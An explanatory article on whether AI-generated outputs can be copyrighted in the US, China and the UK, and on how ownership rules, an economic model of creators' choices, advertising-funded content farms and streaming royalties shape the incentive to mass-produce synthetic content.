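# Copyright in AI Outputs and the Incentive to Mass-Produce Synthetic Content

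## Who can own an AI output, and which commons is at risk

Copyright in AI outputs concerns who, if anyone, owns the text, images, sound and video that generative models produce. These models learn statistical patterns from a very large body of human work, then make new material when a user types an instruction, or prompt. An AI output, or piece of synthetic content, is an item whose expression came mostly from such a model. Most legal systems that have addressed the question deny copyright to outputs that no person shaped, but they disagree about how much shaping is enough. A British statute from 1988 appears to allow copyright even when no person shaped the output.

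Copyright exists largely to give people an incentive to create, and a model can produce a picture or an article for almost nothing. Many people worry that cheap machine-made material is filling the web, where readers must sort through it and AI developers collect it, knowingly or not, to train later models. If owning outputs makes mass production more profitable, a law that denies ownership might reduce the volume. It might also do very little, because a person can sell a picture, or run advertisements beside it, without owning any right in it.

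### What copyright gives an owner

Copyright is the right to stop other people from copying a work, selling copies of it, adapting it, or performing or showing it in public. The owner can sell someone permission to do these things, which is called a licence. Copyright arises automatically, without registration, once an author records a work in some lasting form, and in the United States it usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. American owners generally need the U.S. Copyright Office to decide on their registration application before they can sue.

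Copyright protects expression but not ideas or facts. A painter of a lighthouse at dusk can stop others from copying the painting, but not from painting the same subject. A work must also be original to be protected, which in American law requires at least a small amount of creativity. In *Feist* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court rejected the theory that effort alone earns protection.

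A work without copyright is in the public domain, where anyone may copy, reuse or sell it without permission. Publishers sell Jane Austen's novels, for example, but cannot stop rivals from selling them too. The producer of an AI output may likewise publish and sell it with or without copyright, so the legal question is whether the producer can stop others from copying it.

The human authorship requirement limits copyright to expression made by a person. In the United States it rests on the Copyright Act and on the Constitution, which allows Congress to secure rights to "authors". Before generative AI, a federal appeals court refused protection to a text's messages supposedly from spiritual beings, and later held that a monkey could not sue over photographs it had taken. The most important precedent now is from 1884, when a defendant argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and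 so had no author. The Supreme Court disagreed because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the scene. A person who uses a machine can be an author, but only of what that person contributed.

### The United States: no copyright in raw outputs

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested in American courts whether a work with no claimed human author can be copyrighted. In 2019 he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture generated by his own system, the Creativity Machine. According to *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*, a note on the case by the law firm Sterne Kessler, he listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal in 2023. In March 2025 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Its judges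 reasoned from the Copyright Act as a whole. The Act measures protection by an author's lifetime, provides for the author's heirs and requires a signature to transfer ownership, and they found that none of this makes sense for a machine. They did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The ruling therefore stands, but it is not a Supreme Court precedent.

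*Thaler* does not settle whether a person who prompts an AI can be the author of its output. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously, and the appeals court held that he had waived the argument that he was himself the author. Few people who publish AI outputs would say the machine worked autonomously, since they typed prompts, usually several times, and picked a result.

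The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) mainly addresses whether typing prompts and picking outputs amount to authorship. After receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not make a user the author, given the technology then generally available. It compared the user to a client who commissions a sculpture. Courts had held that a client who gives detailed suggestions contributes ideas, while the sculptor who turns them into a fixed form contributes the expression. The Office considered prompts to be similar instructions, with the model in the sculptor's role.

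To illustrate, staff gave Google's Gemini a long prompt for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture contained the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" also specified in the prompt. The model determined the cat's breed, pose and facial expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

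Several commenters objected that serious users revise their prompts dozens or hundreds of times, much as a painter reworks a canvas until it matches the picture in mind. The Office answered that each revision re-rolls the dice, giving the user more results to choose from but no more control over how any of them comes out, and that the time spent does not count under *Feist*. Choosing the best result does not make the user its author either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, told the Office that a shopper who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery has not become its author.

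Part of this reasoning depends on how models behaved in 2024. A model that followed every instruction would not leave out details the prompt requested, such as the wood. The Office conceded that its answer could change if users gain better control over outputs, but added that systems which rewrite prompts automatically reduce that control. The commissioning argument is stronger, because any description in words, however long, fits an enormous number of pictures, and something other than the user still has to choose one.

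People can still own parts of a work made with AI. The artist Kris Kashtanova gave an image model a hand-drawn illustration and got back a realistic, three-dimensional version. The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the human drawing still visible in it. It refused to register *Suryast*, for which the applicant had a program repaint his own photograph in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the photograph was no longer clearly perceptible in the output. Copyright can also cover creative selection and arrangement. For Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office protected the text and the arrangement of images and words, but not the individual images, which came from Midjourney. Creative edits to an output can qualify too, and a film stays protected as a whole when some of its special effects are synthetic.

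This kind of protection is thin. A rival may not reprint the pages of *Zarya of the Dawn*, but may copy a single Midjourney image from them and sell it on a mug. Under the Office's approach, someone who publishes a thousand unedited outputs a day owns no copyright in any of them. Applicants must disclose any AI material that is more than trivial. The Office has registered hundreds of works containing AI material, but each registration covers only the human contribution.

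No court has yet issued a final ruling on the Office's position on prompts, but *Allen v. Perlmutter*, in the federal court in Colorado, could produce one. Jason Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with an image he made in Midjourney, using what he says were at least 624 prompts. The Office refused registration after he declined to give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a running record of the case, notes that in August 2025 he compared using the program to using a camera, an argument that recalls the Supreme Court's 1884 ruling on copyright in photographs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January 2026, asks the judge to uphold the refusal without a trial. As far as public reports show, the court had not ruled by early December 2026.

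### China: ownership for those who can prove their part

Chinese courts also start from human authorship, but their best-known decision disagrees with the U.S. Copyright Office about prompts. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the plaintiff sued over the unauthorized posting of an image he had made with Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights anyone can download. He had used more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the settings. The Beijing Internet Court found that these choices reflected his own intellectual effort and personal taste, and held that he was the author. The U.S. Copyright Office treats such choices as ideas, which the model then expresses.

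The Beijing judges attached a condition that has no counterpart in American copyright law. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *Li v Liu*, they held that good faith and the public's right to know oblige the owner to state clearly which AI technology or model he used. A legal system can therefore require people who claim ownership of an AI output to label it.

A court in Changshu followed in March 2025. According to Global Law Experts, a legal directory and the least detailed source here, the court protected an AI image because of the user's prompts, selection among several outputs and later editing. A court in nearby Zhangjiagang then took a stricter approach, refusing protection to three images of butterfly-shaped chairs because the plaintiff had no adequate records of the creative process. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025), from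 Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the records had to show clearly that the user had made distinctive choices and changes that altered the initial output.

The Beijing Internet Court, whose earlier ruling began this line of cases, took the same approach in a later one. According to Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright*, the plaintiff had not kept the original generation records and offered re-creations made during the lawsuit. The judges called this an after-the-fact simulation and found for the defendant. Schwegman's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* adds that the ruling survived an appeal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, report that the court began to require complete generation records in September 2025. They also report that in November 2025 a Shanghai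 court treated unstructured, list-like prompts as mere ideas, which is close to the American view.

These judgments do not bind later courts, so a Chinese producer cannot be sure of the outcome. Still, the trend is to make ownership depend on work by the producer. Logging prompts and settings takes almost no effort because software can do it. Making distinctive choices about each image takes human time, which an operation that publishes thousands of items a day is trying to save.

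### The United Kingdom: a rule for works with no human author

On its face, section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 could give someone copyright in an AI output that American law would leave in the public domain. The section covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as the author, and protection lasts fifty years.

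It is unclear how the rule applies to a modern model, because the person who made the arrangements could be the user who typed the prompt or the company that built and runs the system. A deeper difficulty is that copyright requires originality, which courts look for in an author's own creative choices, yet the section applies only where no human author exists. When the government reviewed the rule in 2021 and 2022, it found no case that applied it to AI. The U.S. Copyright Office lists similar provisions in Hong Kong, India and New Zealand, with the same doubt about whether they cover generative models. Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* incorrectly describes the UK rule as unique.

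The UK may not keep this rule. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, proposed removing protection for wholly computer-generated works unless evidence of its value appears, and keeping copyright for works that people make with AI assistance. Most respondents who answered that question in the government's consultation wanted the same. The legal blog IPKat, in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, interprets this as a section under review, with a preference for removal. No repeal appears to have followed by December 2026, so Britain still has a rule that might grant ownership of raw outputs. Ukraine has created a special, shorter right for them outside ordinary copyright.

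The American answer is also common elsewhere. Under South Korea's official guide, a work cannot be registered unless a person contributed creatively to its expression. Japanese guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of the content of the prompts, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs and later corrections. Most EU member states told the Council of the European Union in 2024 that they saw no need for new protection.

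### What the AI companies' terms can and cannot transfer

OpenAI's terms of use state that users own the output, and assign to them all of the company's right, title and interest in it, "if any". Other services have similar clauses, and users who read them may think that the question of ownership is already settled.

The words "if any" matter because a company can assign only the rights it has. If the law recognises no copyright in an image, the user receives none. The clause is still a promise between the company and the user that the company will not later claim the image for itself and that the user may publish and sell it, subject to any other conditions in the terms.

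A contract generally binds only those who entered it. Suppose a user generates a poster and sells it online, and another shop copies the file. The shop never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the user has no contract claim against it. Copyright would give the user a claim, because it binds everyone. The user could make each buyer agree not to copy the poster, but that agreement wouldn't bind anyone who got the file from somebody else.

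So contracts already give a mass producer most of what it needs to publish. It lacks only the power to stop imitators, and the value of that power depends on the business. It may be worth a lot to an illustrator who licenses a few images at a high price, but it might matter little to a content farm, which publishes large volumes of cheap material to collect advertising or platform payments.

### Two commons

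People on both sides of this debate say that they are defending the commons, and they often mean different things by it.

One commons is the public domain, which grows whenever a work is created without an owner. A million people can copy the same unowned picture without using it up. On this view, denying copyright to AI outputs adds to what the public can freely use, and granting it would restrict the use of an enormous amount of new material.

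The other is the shared information pool that readers, buyers and AI developers all draw on, made up of the open web, search results, online marketplaces and crawled archives. Copying a page doesn't use it up, but the pool can still get worse because attention, search rankings and the time to check sources are scarce. A large volume of content degrades the pool no matter who owns the content. The U.S. Copyright Office warned that having vastly more works to choose from could make it harder to find inspiring or enlightening ones.

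If somebody posts 10,000 synthetic photographs of kitchens and no copyright applies, the public domain gains 10,000 pictures that any decorator may use. A person searching for photographs of real kitchens has to sort through the synthetic ones whether or not they have an owner. One commenter in the Office's inquiry feared that a "public domain flood" of cheap foreign AI content would overwhelm American artists. The phrase is coherent because the same files can enlarge the public domain and crowd the pool of content that people search.

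The interests of the two commons can conflict. If denying ownership discourages production, the pool stays cleaner but fewer works enter the public domain. If production continues unchanged, all the works enter the public domain but the pool is no cleaner. The public domain also gains less in practice than in law, because people cannot tell which pictures are free to use. A cautious designer will avoid an unlabelled AI image because someone might own it.

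An ownership rule can affect the shared pool of information in three ways. First, it may change the quantity of synthetic content by raising or lowering what each item earns. Zhang, Fan and Guo (2025), writing about the Beijing judgment, treat the falling marginal cost of making content as a central difficulty here, because copyright's incentives developed around work that was expensive to make. Second, the rule may change labelling. Producers have a reason to hide how much the model did if ownership requires human authorship, but more reason to be open if ownership comes with disclosure, as in *Li v. Liu*. Third, it may affect the pollution of training data, which depends heavily on both quantity and labelling. Developers who can recognise synthetic pages can exclude them or use them deliberately, while those who cannot will take them in with everything else.

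## How ownership changes the decision to produce

Copyright deliberately makes works more expensive to copy than they need to be. A novel or a song takes a lot of work to make but almost none to duplicate. Lutes (2025) explains why that is a problem in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a volume of economists' essays from the U.S. Copyright Office. The author pays up front to write or record the work, a fixed cost that stays the same however many copies sell. A copier avoids that cost. If copiers can enter the market freely, competition pushes the price toward the cost of one more copy, which is about zero for a digital file. The author may then never earn back the original outlay, and someone who expects this may not create the work at all.

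Suppose an illustrator puts $20,000 worth of time into a digital picture book. Three thousand readers would pay $10 for it, and another four thousand would pay only $3. With an exclusive right, the illustrator can charge $10 and take in $30,000, more than the book cost to make. If rivals can give away the same file the next day, the illustrator loses most of the $20,000. But the right also shuts out the other four thousand readers, even though sending them the file would cost nothing. Later authors who want to adapt the book must pay for permission or do without. Economists who accept this case for copyright therefore want only as much exclusivity as it takes to cover the cost of creation.

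### When making a work costs very little

The argument depends on the $20,000. If the illustrator could generate the book in an afternoon, much less income would justify making it.

Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who wrote the chapter on AI outputs in the Copyright Office's volume, expect that copyright protection would lead people to produce more AI works, but they do not count this as a benefit in itself. A model that writes passable songs cheaply will take commissions from human songwriters, but it will also let a singer who could never afford a songwriter make a record. Protection would increase both effects, so it could be worthwhile only if AI works add more value than they displace. Even then, Reimers and Waldfogel argue, copyright restricts access, and that harm is justified only if producers could not otherwise cover their fixed costs. If those costs are low enough, people will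 make the works anyway. Both describe the size of the fixed-cost problem for AI works as largely unstudied.

The judgment in *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing case about a Stable Diffusion image, gives an idea of how much work one picture can take. The plaintiff demonstrated that he had downloaded a free software package from a link under a tutorial video, added two free model files and typed in a description. Nearly all the entries in his list of things the model should avoid came from a post in an online forum. He generated an image, then changed one setting, then another, and then added a few words to the description, generating a new image each time. He sued over the fourth image. He had also spent time learning how the settings behave, but he could use that knowledge for every later picture.

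Music offers a precedent for weaker protection arriving together with lower costs. Reimers and Waldfogel note that file sharing halved recorded music revenue, but the production of new music did not fall. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024), in *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, attribute this to lower costs. Bringing an album to market had traditionally cost roughly a million dollars, but digital tools let an artist record on a phone and distribute the result with little investment. The number of new songs, books and films rose sharply. The precedent shows that a large loss of income need not reduce output if costs fall far enough, though it is not exact, since musicians kept their copyrights and streaming later brought back much of the revenue.

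### A model of who uses AI

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, a paper they revised in December 2025, turn this trade-off into equations. Each creator in their model can make one piece by hand, make one piece with an AI tool, or make nothing. A piece turns out either good, in which case it is worth 1 to consumers, or bad, in which case it is worth 0. A creator who works by hand expects to gain

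βx − cH

where x is the creator's skill, from 0 to 1, and also the chance that a handmade piece turns out good. The symbol β is the share of a good piece's value that its maker can collect under full copyright, with buyers keeping the rest. The cost of making the piece by hand is cH.

A creator who uses AI expects to gain

φβ[λX + (1 − λ)x] − cA − p

where X is the quality of the AI model, also from 0 to 1, and λ is how far the result depends on the model and not on the person. The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of the model's quality and the creator's skill, and it gives the chance that an AI piece turns out good. The creator's own time and effort cost cA, and p is the price of the AI service.

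The remaining parameter, φ, is the strength of protection, measured as the share of a human work's income that an equally good AI work can earn. It equals 1 when the law treats the two alike. Yang and Zhang keep it above zero because people can sell work they do not own, for example directly to a publisher.

Their first proposition is that two skill thresholds divide creators into three groups. The least skilled make nothing, the most skilled work by hand, and those in between use AI. An increase in skill raises the handmade pay-off by β times that increase, but the AI pay-off by only φβ(1 − λ) times it, because the AI does part of the work and weak copyright protection reduces the income from the rest. Working by hand therefore becomes more profitable than using AI once skill is high enough. Depending on the value of φ, the group that makes nothing or the group that works by hand can disappear.

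Yang and Zhang often use cH = 0.3, cA = 0.05, λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 and X = 0.4 in their charts. Competition between AI companies drives p to zero in the first of the model's two periods. With these values, a creator of skill 0.2 has a 20% chance of making something good by hand and a 32% chance with AI. For a creator of skill 0.8, the chance falls from 80% by hand to 56% with AI. Yang and Zhang chose this pattern to match evidence that AI tools help weaker performers most.

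Stronger protection draws in people who would otherwise make nothing, and it moves people who already make things by hand to AI. A creator of skill 0.2 would lose 0.18 by working by hand, but with AI would gain 0.008 when φ is 0.3 and 0.065 when φ is 0.6. A creator of skill 0.6 gains 0.06 by hand. With AI, this creator would gain only 0.036 when φ is 0.3 but 0.123 when φ is 0.6, and so switches to AI at the higher level of protection.

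Yang and Zhang assume that skill is spread evenly among creators. Their formulas then give the following results per 100 creators, rounded to whole numbers except in the first row.

| Strength of protection (φ) | Make nothing | Use AI | Work by hand | Good pieces | Bad pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 46 | 44 | 52 | 39 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 74 | 26 | 51 | 49 |
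| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 44 | 56 |

The first row also shows the outcome without any AI tool, because at this generation cost nobody finds AI worth using until φ reaches about 0.19. At φ = 0.3, 41 of the 46 AI users would otherwise have made nothing. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the remaining non-producers start using AI and a large group of skilled people stop working by hand. Above roughly 0.91, nobody works by hand.

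Yang and Zhang prove a general version of this in Proposition 8. When AI developers have plenty of unused human data, both the amount of AI content and the total income of creators rise with φ. The result is more complicated when developers need newly made human work, because creators can also sell to them. Society as a whole is sure to gain only if the AI model is good enough. In the worked example, total welfare, meaning the value of the good pieces minus the cost of making everything, is 0.36 per creator at φ = 0.3, 0.40 at 0.6 and 0.39 at 1. Consumers gain at first, as the remaining non-producers start making things. Once φ passes about 0.35, consumers do steadily worse, because stronger protection lets creators keep more of the value and because fewer good pieces exist.

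### Falling costs and the effect of denial

Someone with no skill at all earns φβλX from an AI piece and pays cA to make it. That person breaks even when

φ = cA / (λβX)

which is 0.05 / 0.144, or about 0.35, in the example. Once φ is above that level, everybody makes something. If generation costs a tenth as much, so that cA is 0.005, the break-even falls to 0.035. Better models have the same effect, and doubling X to 0.8 would halve it. Denying copyright keeps these producers out only if it pushes φ below the break-even, and the cheaper generation becomes, the harder that is to do. If φ could fall all the way to zero, denial would stop AI production at any positive cost, so the result depends on some income surviving without copyright.

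In this model, when AI generation is cheap, the ownership rule no longer affects how many works exist, only how people make them. With cA at 0.005 and φ at 0.1, all 100 creators make something, 54 with AI and 46 by hand. Raising φ to 0.6 adds no works, but 84 creators now use AI and 16 work by hand. At these costs, a government that denied copyright would not limit the total, but it would keep more people working by hand.

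This pattern partly reflects the assumption that each creator makes one piece. Content farms publish as many articles as are profitable, so the effect of ownership depends on how quickly the earnings from each extra article fall. Suppose that a farm's first article of the day earns $10, its second $5, its third $3.33 and so on, and that without ownership each would earn 30% as much. If an article costs one cent to generate, the farm stops at 1,000 articles with ownership and 300 without. If the cost drops to a tenth of a cent, it stops at 10,000 and 3,000. In this example, denying ownership removes 70% of the articles however cheap they become.

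Suppose instead that earnings fall in a straight line, from about $1 for the first article to nothing for the thousandth, because readers have only so much time. If each article costs one cent to produce, the farm publishes 990 articles with ownership and 967 without. At a tenth of a cent, it publishes 999 and 997, so denying ownership has almost no effect. The claim that denial matters less as costs fall can therefore be relied on only where demand runs out. The effect of denial also depends on whether ownership affects a farm's income. A page that lives on advertising may lose very little when others are free to copy it, in which case its φ is close to 1 whatever the law provides.

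### The case for protection as an incentive

According to the South China Morning Post, Zhu Ge, the judge who presided over *Li v. Liu*, said in a lecture that the ruling aimed to encourage people to create with new tools. Zhu added that it "would deal a blow to the industry" if nothing made with an AI model could count as an artwork.

Yang and Zhang's model supports the direction of this argument. In it, stronger protection brings more people to AI tools and raises what creators earn. In a later period, when developers can charge for their service, it also gives them more reason to improve it. The size of the effect is more doubtful. The plaintiff asked for 5,000 yuan, and the court awarded him 500, about $70. The defendant had argued that AI images sell for very little. A right that produces $70 after months of litigation probably does not raise φ by much for someone who posts pictures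 on social media, but it may be worth more to a company that can use it to get copies taken down.

The Beijing ruling also limited ownership to users who make real creative choices. In the model, this means a creator can obtain full protection (φ = 1) through extra effort. The least skilled creator in the worked example, who would otherwise make nothing, gains 0.094 from an AI piece under full protection. That is nearly twice the cost of generating the piece, and the creator would accept any extra effort that costs less than this gain. A light requirement would therefore discourage few individuals, but it would be a greater burden on a producer who has to meet it for thousands of items. Later Chinese rulings increase that burden by requiring records of distinctive choices.

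Stephen Thaler's claim in the American courts would have removed the effort altogether, because he presented his machine as working on its own. Had he won on those terms, φ could have risen for raw outputs that nobody had worked on. The last row of the table shows the model's prediction for that case. Encouraging people who use new tools, as Zhu wanted to do, doesn't require going that far.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues offer what is probably the best economic argument for protection. They agree that if creating becomes cheap, AI works may not need copyright as a reward for creation. But they point out that a work often needs further investment after it is created. A script costs much less than the film made from it, and a studio may not invest in the film if anyone else can use the same script. They consider a blanket ban on rights in AI outputs "extremely unlikely" to be the best policy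 for society.

Yang and Zhang leave out this later spending, but it is easy to add. A creator of skill 0.5 breaks even on an AI piece at φ = 0.19 if generation is the only expense. If turning the piece into a product costs a further 0.10, the break-even rises to 0.57, and denying copyright could well stop the project. This argument works for films, games and perhaps toys based on AI characters. It applies much less to stock pictures and web articles, which need almost no development before publication. American law also weakens the argument somewhat because it still protects the finished film, although the studio can't stop a rival from shooting another film from the same unowned script.

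De Rassenfosse and colleagues also suggest that companies building the models may need copyright protection for outputs, because customers will not pay much for a tool whose products they cannot own. They are cautious about this argument, since a company that sells access to its model as an online service can set its own price, and that may be reward enough.

### The case against

Some commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office that protecting AI material would encourage more works and so benefit the public, while others said that a proliferation of AI outputs would undermine the incentive for humans to create. The Office opposed change, concluding that nobody had made the case for additional protection, according to its summary in *Inside the Copyright Office's Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) reports that Shira Perlmutter, then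 head of the Office, went further and said that protecting expression determined by a machine would "undermine rather than further the constitutional goals of copyright". Judges in China also disagree about protection. MLex's *China tech-hub judge questions copyright for AI-generated content* (2025) reports that Zhu Jianjun, a senior intellectual property judge in Shenzhen, has argued against it.

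Elmahjub (2025) develops the objection most fully in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*. He starts from the view that works are unowned by default, so anyone who wants an exclusive right must show that the public gains from it. On whose incentive the right would improve, he argues that algorithms have no motives, that developers may already earn enough in other ways, and that a user who typed a short prompt contributed too little to deserve a monopoly over the result.

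The remark about algorithms is true but has little bearing here, because in Yang and Zhang's model the incentive acts on the people who decide whether to run one, and they respond to φ, at least while generation costs something. Elmahjub has a stronger case for doubting that society needs the extra works. In the table, raising φ from 0.3 to 1 adds about nine pieces per hundred creators and reduces the number of good ones by about eight.

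Advocates of protection might reply that the right rewards the human work of selecting, correcting and polishing outputs. Elmahjub answers that professional standards and buyer demand already reward this work. The model gives some reason to doubt that answer, because polishing pays less when others can freely copy the polished version. Under weak protection, extra skill earns an AI user φβ(1 − λ) per unit, which is 0.072 at φ = 0.3 and 0.24 at φ = 1.

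Elmahjub has a solution to that problem, which is to protect only what the person adds and leave the machine's part free for all. American law already does something similar. Yang and Zhang's φ applies to the whole piece and so can't represent such a rule, but a small change to the AI pay-off can, if φ reduces only the income from the machine's part:

β[φλX + (1 − λ)x] − cA

With φ at 0.3, about 79 creators in 100 would then use AI, 19 would work by hand and 3 would make nothing. The table shows 74 using AI at a uniform φ of 0.6. The calculation overstates the rule's effect because it assumes that a creator can collect the full value of the human part while anyone may copy the rest. Still, it suggests that protecting human additions can draw skilled people toward AI tools but does not help people who add nothing.

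Elmahjub also rejects the idea that owning outputs would help pay the artists whose work trained the models. The right would belong to the user, and the user would have no obligation to share any money with the artists.

Neither side has measured the effect its argument relies on. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the British government reviewed its rule protecting computer-generated works in 2022, concluded that removing the protection might either promote or discourage innovation, and left the rule unchanged.

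### What the model leaves out

Works do not compete in Yang and Zhang's model. The share of value that a creator can collect, β, stays at 0.6 whether 50 or 100 people are producing. A human illustrator in the model may switch to AI, but never loses income because other people did. De Rassenfosse and colleagues think abundance could turn much creative content into a commodity, as the papermaking machine did to paper in the nineteenth century. If abundance cut β from 0.6 to 0.5, the share of creators who could profit by working by hand would fall from 50% to 40%, even if none of them used AI. Anything that increases volume, including protection for AI outputs, would then discourage human work in a way that the table does not capture.

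Bad pieces also do no harm in the model, because they are worth zero and nobody spends time opening them. On the actual web, a reader has to look at a bad page to find out that it is bad, and search engines and marketplaces have to rank it. The worked example has one bad piece for every three good ones without AI, and more bad pieces than good at φ = 1. If each bad piece wasted some of the public's time, the level of protection that maximizes total welfare would be slightly lower than Yang and Zhang's method implies. At a loss of 0.1 per bad piece, a third of the cost of making a piece by hand, it would fall from about 0.71 to about 0.66. Reimers and Waldfogel do not count search costs in this way, but they raise the related concern that consumers may become less willing to pay for trusted material if AI systems produce tarnished versions of it.

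Yang and Zhang also treat each piece as either human or AI, and assume that others can tell which it is. In the introduction to the economists' volume, Lutes describes a broad spectrum from a spelling checker to a one-word prompt, and Reimers and Waldfogel doubt that anyone could draw a clear line across it. A novelist who uses AI for a first draft and rewrites every sentence would fall into the AI group in the model, though she would probably own the finished text in the United States.

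The model treats one good piece as being as useful as another, and this neglect of variety could be its most important omission in the long run. Reimers and Waldfogel stress that nobody can reliably predict which creative works will succeed, so new styles and genres come out of large numbers of varied attempts. If AI makes attempts cheaper, there will be more of them, and a few may turn out very well. Reimers and Waldfogel explain the benefits of earlier digital tools in this way, since those tools let in many works that publishers and record companies would have rejected. But if AI mostly produces formulaic work, extra pieces add little and may crowd out the riskier human projects from which new genres come. They leave open which will happen. An incentive that increases the number of works is worth much more in the first case than in the second.

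## Income from AI content that needs no copyright

People can sell work they do not own, so φ, the strength of protection, stays above zero without copyright. Its value then depends on who pays the producer and for what. Copying costs the producer money only if the copies draw customers away or the payer wants an exclusive right. Much of the money behind mass-produced AI content comes from companies that pay per visit, play or page read and seldom ask who owns the content.

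*Copyright alone cannot protect the future of creative work* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, predicts the opposite. It argues that newcomers have much less incentive to make AI songs and books if they can't copyright them, because others would immediately copy anything popular and give it away. That is probably right about popular works, but a song that only forty people have played is not worth copying. φ may therefore be low for an occasional AI hit and close to 1 for the thousands of obscure items published alongside it, which are the ones that crowd catalogues and search results.

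### Advertising on content farms

In programmatic advertising, the owner of a content farm signs up with an advertising company and adds the company's code to every page. When a reader opens a page, software auctions the advertising space in a fraction of a second. The winner pays when its advertisement is shown or clicked, and the site's owner receives a share. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, notes that the industry delivers these advertisements without regard to the nature or quality of the website. The auction also includes no check on whether the owner holds copyright in the article.

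Copying reduces this income only a little. If an article draws 1,000 visits and a copy on another site diverts 100 of them, the farm keeps 90% of its revenue, so φ is 0.9. A rival also has little reason to copy the article, because it can have its own model rewrite the same news story. Copyright in the first article would not prevent that, since copyright does not protect facts.

NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news websites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. NewsGuard finds the sites with a detector made by Pangram Labs, which flags those where a substantial part of the text appears to be AI-generated, and its analysts then remove the false positives. A site counts only if an average reader would assume that people wrote it and it does not clearly disclose its use of AI. NewsGuard's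 public tracker also requires strong evidence that nobody is properly checking the articles, such as a chatbot's error messages left in the text.

These criteria make the count a minimum. The journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of them, an average of at least 25 sites each. Many of their articles translate or paraphrase the work of real journalists. The sites make their money from advertising, and many of their readers come through Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones.

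Some content farms do not need advertising income. NewsGuard linked 358 of the 3,006 sites it counted to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation whose backers presumably care more about readers than revenue. Neither copyright nor an advertising boycott is likely to have much effect on these sites.

Large companies help to fund AI content farms, usually without knowing it. NewsGuard reported earlier that as many as 141 major brands had advertised on such sites within two months. In October 2025 a farm called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its sponsorship of the Super Bowl, a sponsorship Coca-Cola does not have. Expedia, AT&T and several other well-known companies had advertisements on that story. The brand count does not measure how much money the sites received, and NewsGuard sells advertisers a service for avoiding these sites, so it benefits when advertisers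 worry about them. The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, found that about 15% of the programmatic advertising spending it examined in 2023 went to sites built mainly to carry advertisements, a broader group that includes sites written by people.

A company can also earn money from AI content by buying a site that already has readers. Brown Brothers Media acquired struggling news sites and ran them as AI content farms until September 2026, when it halted publishing after an investigation by the magazine Futurism. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) note in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that the halt may not last.

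### Streaming royalties

Each music service divides its revenue every month among artists, record labels, songwriters and publishers, as Cooke (2026) explains in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, so money that goes to one track leaves less for the rest. Suppose a service has $1 million to share and its listeners play 200 million tracks, which makes each play worth half a cent. If someone adds 2 million fake plays, the value of each play falls by about 1%, and the fake plays collect about $9,900 that would otherwise have gone to people with real listeners.

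Most independent musicians reach these services through a distributor, a company that delivers tracks to all the services at once. The distributor requires uploaders to declare that they hold the necessary rights, but it does not usually ask for proof that a person composed the music.

Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most detailed figures on AI music because it runs its own detector on the tracks it receives. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. In January 2025 it received about 10,000 a day. But AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025. If 85% of all AI music plays were fraudulent, the remaining plays would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of plays on the service.

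Deezer concludes that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud, which goes a little beyond its evidence about plays. Thousands of hobbyists could upload songs that neither people nor bots ever play, and those songs would not show up in the 85% figure. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, so it stands to gain from alarm about AI music.

AI tracks account for little listening, but many people come across them. Deezer (2026) checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026, and nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track. In a survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

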